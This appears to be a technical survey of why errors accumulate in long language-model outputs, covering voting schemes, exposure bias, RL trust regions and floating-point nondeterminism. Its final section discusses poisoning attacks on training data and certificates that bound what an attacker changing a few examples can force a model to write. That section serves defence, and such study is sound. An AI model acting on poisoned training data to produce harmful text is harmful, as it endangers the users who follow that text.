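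MAKER's developers checked for such questions by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves. The model got no move wrong both times, which suggests that errors weren't concentrated on a few moves in the sample. But the sample covered only about 1% of the puzzle, so it had about a 99% chance of missing any particular bad move.

Some moves in the full run were harder. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won, because some answers were based on reading a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, which put disk 14 on top instead of disk 2. The rule for discarding answers also seems to have mattered more than the average error rate suggests. Without it, the first two answers were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent and equally likely on every move.

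### When more votes make it worse

Suppose the model has an error rate of 0.1% on every step of a million-step run except one, where it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That step raises the average error rate by less than one in a million. But if an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the vote picks the right answer on that step only 23% of the time, so the chance of a flawless run falls from 99.9% to 23%. Raising the required lead to ten lowers the chance to 1.7%, because when the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, a larger lead makes that answer more likely to win.

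Majority voting has made results worse in practice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) studied a model that judges whether coding agents' work meets given criteria. It separated the criteria that the model usually judged correctly from the 19.8% that it usually got wrong. On the latter, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three and 2.4% with seven. (It was necessarily 0% with nine, because the same nine runs determined which criteria went into the group.) In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting made results worse on 57% of a set of hard science questions for one family of small models and on 66% for another.

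A right answer with less than half the votes can win if the wrong answers differ from one another, but it loses if they are all the same. In Bay and Yearick's data, voting picked the right answer for 45% of the problems, although the model solved only 20% of them in more than half of its attempts.

### A few hard moves in Checkers Jumping

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this kind of agreement in another puzzle. Checkers Jumping starts with n red checkers on the left of a row, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The two colours have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt gave the strategy and each call made one move. *LEAD* also used MAKER's voting rule, with a lead of three, but did not discard suspicious answers as MAKER did.

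On most moves the models almost never made an error, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers per side, and GPT-5.2 was too once there were 15. The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. In a long block of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number.

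With voting, the length of a run can have little effect on whether it succeeds. GPT-5.2 solved the 14-checker puzzle in 100% of runs and the 16-checker puzzle in 96%, but it never solved the 15-checker puzzle, even though that one takes 255 moves and the 16-checker puzzle takes 288. A constant error rate per move can't explain this pattern, but a single move that the model consistently gets wrong can.

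Such a move is fatal when the task is split into isolated steps, because no later call detects the error. Agents that keep their history often do little better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied three domains where such agents are already in use. It concludes that they fail on long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse an early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short ones.

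### Approaching the hard move from earlier

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), relies on the fact that a move can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of the 15-checker puzzle right 50% of the time when it started at that move. When it started earlier and wrote out several moves in a row, it got that move right 74% of the time from one move earlier and every time from two moves earlier.

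LEAD first samples as many single-move answers as there are checkers per side and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one move leads by three votes.

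Discarding the contradictory sequences helps because GPT-5.2 tends to stay right once it has made a correct first move. In the example, nearly all the sequences that started one move earlier and got that move right also got the hard move right. If half the votes come from these sequences and half from the current position, about 75% of the votes should be correct, which is high enough for voting to work again.

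| Model and checkers per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting, lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, LEAD helped most where plain voting failed completely, though plain voting did better than LEAD with Qwen at 14 checkers. For o4-mini, combining votes from different starting points mattered most. Removing it cut success at 13 checkers from 76% to zero, while removing the ability to look ahead past the current move cut it to 28%.

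LEAD uses more tokens than plain voting. At 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per attempt with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. LEAD's first stage can also fail if all the model's answers agree on the same mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 17 answers will all agree on it in 42% of cases, but 70 answers will in only 3%. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of answers to 70 for GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers and Qwen at 16. The GPT-5.2 runs then used about 43.5 million tokens each, or roughly 135,000 per move.

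This puzzle may have a fix that takes much less computation. The number of checkers of each colour never changes, so a program can reject any board with too many or too few. MAKER's format check does the same for disks. Most of the errors that Pushkin and Abbé inspected on the hardest moves were miscounts, so such a check might leave mainly correct answers to vote on. They did not test this, though they suggest numbering the checkers or the cells to prevent miscounts.

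A check like this can only remove the errors it detects. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that retries each step until an answer passes a check. More retries make the system less likely to get stuck, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. To guarantee a 90% chance that every accepted step is right, that share must stay below about 0.1% for 100 steps, and below one in ten million for a run as long as MAKER's.

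## Training on one token at a time

The error rates in the last two sections came from models continuing their own output, whereas training measures how well a model predicts each next token of an existing text. At each position, the model receives the text's own prefix and produces a next-token distribution. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that comes next in the text, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the model's own output never enters this loss. Researchers call this method teacher forcing.

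In use, the model continues its own text. One odd token can produce a prefix unlike anything in the training data, and a low average loss doesn't limit the error rate on such prefixes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. According to *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015), the models of the time rarely recovered from an unlikely prefix and instead generated seemingly random strings. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured looks like a milder form of the same problem.

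### What an error rate on correct prefixes implies

Robotics researchers ran into exposure bias before language modellers did. In imitation learning, a program watches an expert, such as a human driver, and learns to predict the expert's next action. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the expert is whoever wrote the text. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from a learner's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps.

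*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. Suppose the learner has an error rate of ε per step while it is on the expert's path, and is lost for good after its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and every step from t to T is then a mistake, which makes T − t + 1 of them. The expected number of mistakes is therefore

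εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1) ≤ ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

At an error rate of 0.001, this sum comes to about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and 368 in 1,000. If errors had no lasting effect, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

A learner can do this badly even if it can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a model only has to repeat the previous bit, and it miscopies one bit in 1,000. After a slip, it copies the wrong bit until another slip flips it back. Over 1,000 bits it gets about 284 wrong on average, although its error rate on correct prefixes is 0.1%. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example with the same formula to show that the growth with T² is real and not a weakness of the proof.

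Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in every situation the learner gets into. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear in T. When a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, so the growth can be quadratic again.

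DAgger needs an expert to consult, but most people who write web text can't be asked how they would continue a model's flawed paragraph. Scheduled sampling is a substitute that doesn't need an expert. It replaces some of the true tokens in the training prefixes with the model's own, and increases the share as training goes on.

### If the right model is among the candidates

The T² bound takes the per-token error rate as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead bounds the error of whole generated sequences in terms of n, the number of training sequences, and gives a much better guarantee.

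By the chain rule, minimizing the usual loss is the same as choosing the model that makes the complete training sequences most probable. Standard results about this method, maximum likelihood, bound the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution p over whole outputs and the learned one q:

h²(p, q) = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))², summed over all complete outputs x

It lies between 0 and 2, and the total variation distance is never more than its square root. If training chooses from N candidate models and one of them is exactly right, then with probability at least 1 − δ

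h²(p, q) ≤ 2 · ln(N/δ) / n

The length T doesn't appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0037 and the total variation distance at most 0.06, whether the sequences have a hundred tokens or a million. (Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, but the result extends to such classes, with a measure of their complexity in place of ln N.)

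The bound depends on how the class of candidates is built. A transformer, the standard design for language models, uses the same weights at every position, so the number of weights to learn doesn't grow with the length of the text. If each position had its own trained model, ln N and the bound would both grow in proportion to T.

The proof is easiest to follow when the expert always chooses the same next token after a given prefix. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert have seen identical prefixes, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same on the learner's own runs as on the expert's training sequences. If the whole output gets one score between 0 and 1, a run with a disagreement can lose at most 1, whatever happens afterwards. If each step is scored separately, the loss can reach T, the number of steps, and the bound grows linearly with T.

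This doesn't contradict the copying example. A model that miscopies one bit in 1,000 makes at least one error in 63% of 1,000-bit sequences. If a perfect copier is among the candidates, training needs only a modest number of sequences to select it. Errors can do more damage in longer sequences, but those sequences also contain more evidence against a model that makes errors.

Human text is more random than this expert, since the same prefix can continue in many ways. For a random expert, the bound on the loss in score shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, but it still doesn't depend on T when each output gets one score. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did no worse on longer runs. The performance of small transformers generating text was also largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear.

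### If it isn't

No real language model can exactly represent the process that produced its training text, and without that assumption the guarantee breaks down. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the learned model with the best one available. Let OPT be the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the truth and any model in the class. The aim is a guarantee of the form

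h²(truth, learned model) ≤ C · OPT + a term that vanishes with more data

For ordinary next-token training, the factor C can be of order T or worse. If OPT is 0.0001, the best model is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the truth. If C is 1,000, the squared distance can be as high as 0.1, which allows a total variation distance of 0.32.

A better per-token loss won't fix this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses has a worst-case factor of order T or more, and that a modified log loss gets close to that limit. Their result covers the losses used in methods like DAgger. A procedure that compares candidate models on whole sequences achieves a constant factor, so the training data contain enough information to do better. But the procedure is impractical because it has to solve a min-max problem over the whole model class.

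*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how the factor arises. The outputs are strings of T bits, here with T = 10,000, and the model has a single adjustable number θ between 0 and 1. For one prompt in 10,000, the correct output is all ones. For every other prompt, it is a string of fair coin flips. The same θ controls both cases. At θ = 0 the model flips fair coins everywhere, which is exactly right for the common prompts but almost never produces the correct output for the rare ones. Raising θ to 1 increases the chance that each bit is a one to 73% on rare prompts and, as a side effect, to 50.25% on common ones.

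| Setting | Chance of a one, rare prompts | Chance of a one, common prompts | KL divergence of whole outputs | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.0002 |
| θ = 1 | 73% | 50.25% | 0.44 nats | 0.062 |

Training results in θ = 1. On a rare prompt, this setting lowers the loss by 0.38 nats on each of 10,000 tokens. Such prompts come up once in 10,000 times, so the average reduction is 0.38 nats per output. On common prompts, the slight bias adds only 0.125 nats per output. The reduction on rare prompts outweighs this increase because it adds up over the length of the output.

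But the model still almost never gets the rare outputs right, because a 73% chance per bit almost never gives 10,000 ones in a row, and now the common outputs are wrong too. About 40% of true outputs to common prompts contain more than 5,012 ones, compared with about 60% of the model's. The squared Hellinger distance is about 300 times what it was at θ = 0, and this ratio grows in proportion to T. More data wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Exposure bias isn't a cause either, because each bit depends only on the prompt and not on earlier bits.

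Jiang and colleagues then find that an efficient algorithm that must return a model from the class can limit the damage to a factor of about √T, or 100 at 10,000 tokens. When the model has fewer than √T parameters, the factor is at most on the order of the number of parameters. For these small models, the algorithm fits a model to each of many subsets of the data and compares the results on fresh sequences. In the example, a subset without rare prompts would give a θ near 0. For larger models, the algorithm reweights the training sequences so that a few extreme ones can't dominate the fit.

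They also prove that no efficient algorithm of this kind can do better than √T for models of every size, assuming that fast randomized algorithms can't solve all problems in NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe. The results are for a simple family of models with two possible tokens and fixed features, not for transformers. An efficient algorithm that is allowed to return a model outside this family might still beat √T.

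### The same training measured by KL divergence

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measure error by the KL divergence between distributions over whole outputs, and find that ordinary training achieves an error within a constant factor of the best model's in the class, however long the outputs are, because minimizing the training loss also minimizes this divergence. The part of the error caused by limited data does grow in proportion to the output length T, but more data reduces it.

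The table shows why both results can hold. The setting θ = 1 has the lowest KL divergence, so training achieves a factor of 1. But even this lowest divergence is at least 0.44 nats, while the smallest squared Hellinger distance shrinks toward zero as T grows. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 can add at most 0.0002 to the squared Hellinger distance, however badly the model handles it, but its contribution to the KL divergence has no such cap.

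The excess of ones on common prompts is a real defect that a simple count would detect, so Xu and colleagues seem too dismissive when they call the factor of T an artifact of the metric. KL divergence is the right measure for someone compressing text, because each improbable token takes more bits to encode. Hellinger distance is more relevant to someone who wants to know how often outputs will go wrong.

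### Text that is hard to write from left to right

Better training can't remove every limit. Writing a number followed by its prime factors is hard for any efficient left-to-right generator, even one whose designer knows the target distribution perfectly. Arnon and colleagues credit this example to a 2023 observation by Wu. The number determines its factors, but they look random to an efficient program, so the model's loss on them stays high. No amount of data will lower it unless factoring is easy. This means the model can't achieve the small per-token error that a guarantee would assume.

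Arnon and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. They add up how random each next token looks to an efficient observer who has seen the true prefix, and compare the total with the actual randomness of the complete string. An efficient left-to-right generator with a small KL error exists if and only if the two amounts are close. In the factoring example they are far apart, because the factors look random to an efficient observer even though the number determines them.

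A generator with private memory can get around the limit by choosing the primes first, as an ordinary program does. A small memory isn't enough, because a generator without memory can imitate k bits of memory with a program about 2^k times as large. A model that can insert tokens anywhere could instead write the primes first and then put the product in front of them. Models that reason before they answer can presumably pick the primes in their reasoning and start the reply with the product. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only generators whose entire text is the output.

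### Clipping the change in each token

Reinforcement learning scores whole answers but controls training token by token. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a checker scores each one. Training then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less probable. Because generating answers takes a lot of compute, developers use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the one that wrote the answers, and the more it differs, the less informative the old answers are about it.

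The standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, limit this drift by clipping. For each token in an answer, they compute the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the score pushes the token's probability up, the token stops contributing to the update once the ratio rises above an upper limit, such as 1.28. If the score pushes it down, the token stops contributing once the ratio falls below a lower limit, such as 0.8. Clipping never blocks updates that move the ratio back toward 1.

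*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a next-token distribution has changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of 2, although hardly any probability has moved. One that falls from 0.9 to 0.75 has a ratio of 0.83, within the limits, although 15 percentage points have moved to other tokens. Ratios also multiply along the answer. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, far inside the limits, the whole answer has become about 21,000 times as probable.

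*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) studies when an update is guaranteed to improve the model. The algorithm estimates the gain in average score from answers sampled before the update, so a guarantee requires a bound on the error in this estimate. Let D be the largest KL divergence between the old and new next-token distributions after any prefix the model can reach. At each step, the error is at most proportional to the change in the next-token distribution times the drift in the distribution of prefixes so far. By Pinsker's inequality, the first factor is at most of order √D. The classical argument allows the drift to grow by another √D at every step, and summing over all T steps bounds the total error by T(T − 1)D.

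Li and colleagues tighten the bound on the drift. KL divergence adds up over the prefix, so Pinsker's inequality limits the drift at step t to about √(tD), and the total becomes (4/3) · T^1.5 · D. A third bound uses the divergence of the whole sequence, which can be much smaller than TD if only a few tokens change. The table uses their example, with D = 0.0001 and a whole-sequence divergence of 0.01 nats. The last column gives the length at which each bound reaches 1, the largest possible difference between two average scores.

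| Bound on the error of the estimated gain | Growth with length | At 4,096 tokens | Reaches 1 at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 100 tokens |
| With slower drift | T^1.5 | 35 | 380 tokens |
| With the sequence's total KL divergence | T, if the total stays fixed | 8.2 | 500 tokens |
| With its total variation distance | T, if the total stays fixed | 4.1 | 1,000 tokens |

At 4,096 tokens, even the best of the new bounds is too weak to be useful, although the paper describes them as non-vacuous. To guarantee any improvement, the estimated gain would have to exceed 4.1, but the real gain can't be more than 1.

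All these bounds depend on D, and clipping doesn't control D. It drops some tokens from the update but leaves the two models as far apart as before. It also looks only at the tokens that appear in the answers, while D covers every prefix the model could reach. And because it works in one direction only, it lets through some of the largest ratios. The programs that generate answers and those that train on them round numbers differently, and in models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which ones handle it. A token might then have a probability of 0.001 in one program and 0.9 in the other. If the ratio is 900 and the answer scored badly, clipping doesn't apply, and that one token can dominate the update. (The paper's own example has the two probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of 1/900.)

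### Dropping whole answers

Trust Region Masking drops an entire answer if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. A variant uses the average divergence over the answer instead. The guarantee still requires the threshold to hold for every reachable prefix, including those that no sampled answer contains. If this condition holds, the method drops no answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the share of accepted answers as a diagnostic. Many rejections show that the condition fails, but a high acceptance rate can't prove that it holds.

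Long answers are also more likely to be dropped because they have more tokens. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the method would drop about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 80% of 16,000-token ones.

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. With clipping, the gap between the generating and training programs widened and scores on the 2025 AIME fell. Masking kept the gap small, and scores improved steadily, with a threshold of either 0.05 for the worst token or 0.001 for the average. Thresholds twice as loose worked only when used together. A worst-token threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the D in the table. At that value the T^1.5 bound exceeds 1 within ten tokens, so the theory can't explain why training stayed stable.

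### Stricter limits for early tokens

The earlier a token comes, the more text a change in it affects. Mao and colleagues account for this in CPPO, which goes back to masking single tokens. It measures the total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions and allows less of it at the start of an answer than at the end. In most of their tests, the limit rises modestly, from 0.15 for the first token to about 0.19 for the last. CPPO also tracks the average distance so far. Once that average exceeds a much lower threshold, 0.015 for one of the models, CPPO lowers the limit for the next token. As with clipping, updates that bring a token's ratio back toward 1 always count.

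The bound on the estimate's error still grows as T². With these settings it is an eighth of the bound for a uniform limit of 0.15, but for an answer of 8,000 tokens it is still about 360,000, even though the maximum score is 1. The case for CPPO therefore rests on its test results. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026 by four Qwen3 models. DPPO uses the same distance measure as CPPO but with a uniform limit.

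| Method | 1.7B, already post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, with ratio clipping | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, worst token | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Each figure is a method's best score during training on the same contest problems, so all of them are probably somewhat too high, but they were chosen the same way for every method. Trust Region Masking beat clipping on the two smaller base models. On the largest, only its average form beat clipping, and its worst-token form did very badly. The largest model wrote answers of up to 16,000 tokens, twice the limit for the others, so the bias against long answers may be the cause, though Mao and colleagues did not test this.

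They did test whether the positions of the strict and loose limits matter. Assigning the same limits to random positions gave lower scores than putting the strict ones first. The running average and the position-dependent limits each beat DPPO when used alone, and worked best together. In another comparison, CPPO used KL divergence with the two looser thresholds that Li and colleagues had combined. It scored higher than Trust Region Masking, which used the same thresholds and only matched DPPO.

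## Small disturbances and long outputs

Small, unwanted disturbances can arise when two graphics chips round numbers differently, a user types an extra space, or an attacker slips a few bad examples into the training data. A model is locally stable if a small change in its input, weights or arithmetic changes the next-token distribution only slightly, given the same prefix. This guarantee covers each step separately, and whether the whole output stays the same depends on how much more probable the top token was than the runner-up at each step.

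### The lead of the top token

A model computes its next-token distribution from a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Suppose a disturbance changes no score by more than δ. At worst it lowers the top score by δ and raises the second by δ, so the gap between them shrinks by 2δ. If the gap was more than 2δ, greedy decoding still picks the same token.

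The rest follows by induction. If the lead exceeds 2δ at every position in the original output, both runs produce the same first token, because they start from the same prompt, apart from any disturbance to the prompt itself. They then have the same prefix, so they produce the same second token, and so on. The disturbed run therefore returns exactly the original output, however long it is. The leads after other prefixes don't matter, because the disturbed run never reaches those prefixes.

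The condition is hard to meet in long outputs because it has to hold at every position. If one position in 1,000 is a near tie that the disturbance flips, and such positions occur independently, a 100-token output has about a 90% chance of staying unchanged. For a 5,000-token output, the chance is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. This is LeCun's formula again, but the usual reply to it doesn't work here because later tokens can't make two different texts identical, even though both texts can still reach the same answer.

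### Rounding errors

Speculative decoding isn't exact in practice because the rounding in a sum depends on the order of the additions. In floating-point arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get different answers at different times of day, even with greedy decoding. The paper proposes writing the server's low-level programs, called kernels, so that they add in the same order for every batch size.

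Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four models with greedy decoding. They ran each model with 32-bit numbers (FP32) and with two 16-bit formats, FP16 and the less precise BF16. For each format, they used 12 settings, combining two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation across the 12 settings on problems from the 2024 AIME. For length, this standard deviation is calculated for each problem and then averaged.

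| Model | Accuracy in points: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length in tokens: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The first two models reason at length before answering and could write up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the other two, so they have many more chances to hit a near tie. The contest has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points, which makes the accuracy figures look worse than they are. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the spread in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points. FP32 didn't remove all variation there either, since the length of the reasoning models' answers still varied by about 140 tokens.

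In one of the near ties, a small disturbance was enough to change the most likely token. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The 5.9-point lead in the first run corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart.

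Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, found that using FP32 throughout makes generation 4.2 to 13.1 times slower. They also found that most of the arithmetic inside the kernels already uses 32 bits, and that the main source of error is rounding to 16 bits when results pass from one kernel to the next. These errors grow as they pass through the model's layers, but they rarely change an answer until they reach a threshold, above which they do so much more often. Even 1% of the squared error that builds up in BF16 is above that threshold, so fixing one or two bad layers isn't enough.

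Their remedy, HEAL, splits each intermediate result into a 16-bit number and a 16-bit remainder, and multiplies both on the chip's fast 16-bit hardware. It also stores the model's working memory of earlier tokens as 16-bit integers, which waste fewer bits than BF16 on the range of values that occur. HEAL was as reproducible as FP32 on the tasks they tested, and took 70% to 120% more time per token than BF16. It is designed to keep δ small compared with the leads, not to make every bit match, so near ties can still flip, but less often.

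### How often tokens flip

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested the margin argument on a model with half a billion parameters. They compared the tokens it chose at 32,640 positions when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. With FP16, the chosen token changed at 62 positions, all among the 4% where the top token led by less than 0.05. In a later run on a different chip, it changed at 45 positions with FP16, 320 with BF16 and none with FP32.

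The BF16 figure is about 1%, ten times the rate in the example above. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports rates between 0.3% and 1.3% for five models of up to 14 billion parameters. At a rate of 0.5% per token, half of all outputs would have changed by about the 140th token.

Flips also seem to occur roughly independently, as the simple formula assumes. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on school mathematics problems, 256 answers averaging 119 tokens contained 197 flips. If flips were independent, about 54% of the answers would contain at least one; the measured share that changed was 53.8%.

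They then trained the model to produce larger leads by penalizing it whenever the top two scores were too close. The share of answers that changed fell to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. Training made near ties rarer but could not change how the chip rounds, and the remaining flips occurred at the same typical lead as before, 0.125.

MarginGate runs the model normally and, when the lead falls below a threshold, recomputes that step with a slower method that always gives the same result. On the test sets, recomputing 19% of the steps made every output of Llama-3.1-8B reproducible. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has more near ties and needed half its steps recomputed. If δ had a proved upper bound, a threshold of 2δ would guarantee identical outputs. Chu and colleagues have no such bound, so they use the smallest threshold that worked on a calibration set.

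### Until the first different token

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same chip. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs in the two formats, depending on the model and the task. For one small model, the top token's median lead over the second was about 0.00001 where two runs split, and half of these splits occurred at exact ties in BF16. At matching positions in runs that did not split, the median lead was 5.9.

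Before the split, the disturbance doesn't build up from one token to the next. Chu and colleagues tracked the model's stored internal state for each token and found that the difference between two runs stayed flat until the first different token, where it jumped by a factor of 12 to 82. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, saw the same pattern after adding a tiny disturbance to the prompt's internal representation. The difference between the runs could even shrink while the tokens matched, but it grew quickly after the first mismatch. About 90% of pairs behaved this way, though they compared whole runs in only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

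Choosing a token works like rounding to the nearest whole number. As long as both runs choose the same token, small differences in the scores don't appear in the text, and the next step starts with the same new token. The disturbance then remains only in the model's stored state, which can still affect later tokens. When Jaca and colleagues limited how far back the model could attend, the disturbed prompt sometimes fell outside that range before the runs had chosen different tokens, and in those cases their outputs never diverged.

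Agent runs are long enough that two runs of the same agent will almost certainly diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that two runs of one coding agent typically diverge at token 5 with ordinary sampling and at token 56 with temperature 0, which is meant to give greedy decoding.

How much a split matters depends on the task. In Du and colleagues' tests of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 26% of its programs were identical in the two formats, but 98% had the same test results. On school mathematics problems, the same model's answer switched between right and wrong on 19% of prompts. Sudden changes within a single run are only moderately predictive of a wrong answer. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored each run by its sharpest shift in the next-token distribution, combined with the model's uncertainty at that point.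 Wrong answers scored higher than right ones in 66% to 74% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Models often recovered from early shifts, but less often from late ones.

### Voting against poisoned training data

Unlike rounding errors, poisoning attacks are deliberate. In a poisoning attack, someone changes part of the training data to make the model misbehave. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) develops certificates, which are proven limits on what an attacker can achieve by changing a given number of training examples.

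One method splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. To generate text, all the models vote on the next token. Each example belongs to one part, so changing it can affect only one model. At worst, that model moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. A lead of 2k + 1 votes therefore withstands k changed examples. This is the margin argument with votes in place of scores, except that the largest possible disturbance is now known exactly, since k changes can move no token's total by more than k.

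The certificate for a token assumes a fixed prefix. If the attacker can change the third token, the models will vote on the tenth after a different text, and the original vote count no longer means anything. To certify a whole passage, every token in it must withstand k changes, so the passage is only as secure as its weakest token. Voting on whole phrases instead would need fewer rounds, but the models would tend to split their votes among slightly different wordings, which leaves smaller leads. (Other certificates avoid the dependence on each prefix by sampling whole answers.)

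Requiring every token to stay the same is also stricter than most users need. An attack that makes a cleaning guide start with "To" instead of "You" harms nobody, but one that makes it tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia could. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also certify that an attacker can't make the model produce a given phrase. Forcing one takes more changes than altering the text at all.

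For example, suppose 20 models give 13 votes to one token, 5 to a second and 2 to a third. The lead is 8, so the certificate guarantees that the winner stays the same after 3 changes. To make a token with no votes win, the attacker has to move 7 votes, since after 6 the original winner still leads 7 to 6.

The table shows the average certified length, in tokens, for a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts. The run-off method holds a second vote between the top two tokens. The last row comes from a separate test with slightly less random sampling.

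| What the certificate covers | 1 changed example | 5 changed examples | 9 changed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token changes, simple vote | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| No token changes, with run-off | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| The attacker can't produce a given harmful text | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

The last row uses a demanding test. It assumes that the model has already written the first part of the harmful text and checks whether an attacker could make it write the next token. Blocking any one token of a phrase would be enough to block the whole phrase. But the certificate, as defined, covers only an exact phrase that begins right after the prompt, not a paraphrase or the same phrase after a different opening.

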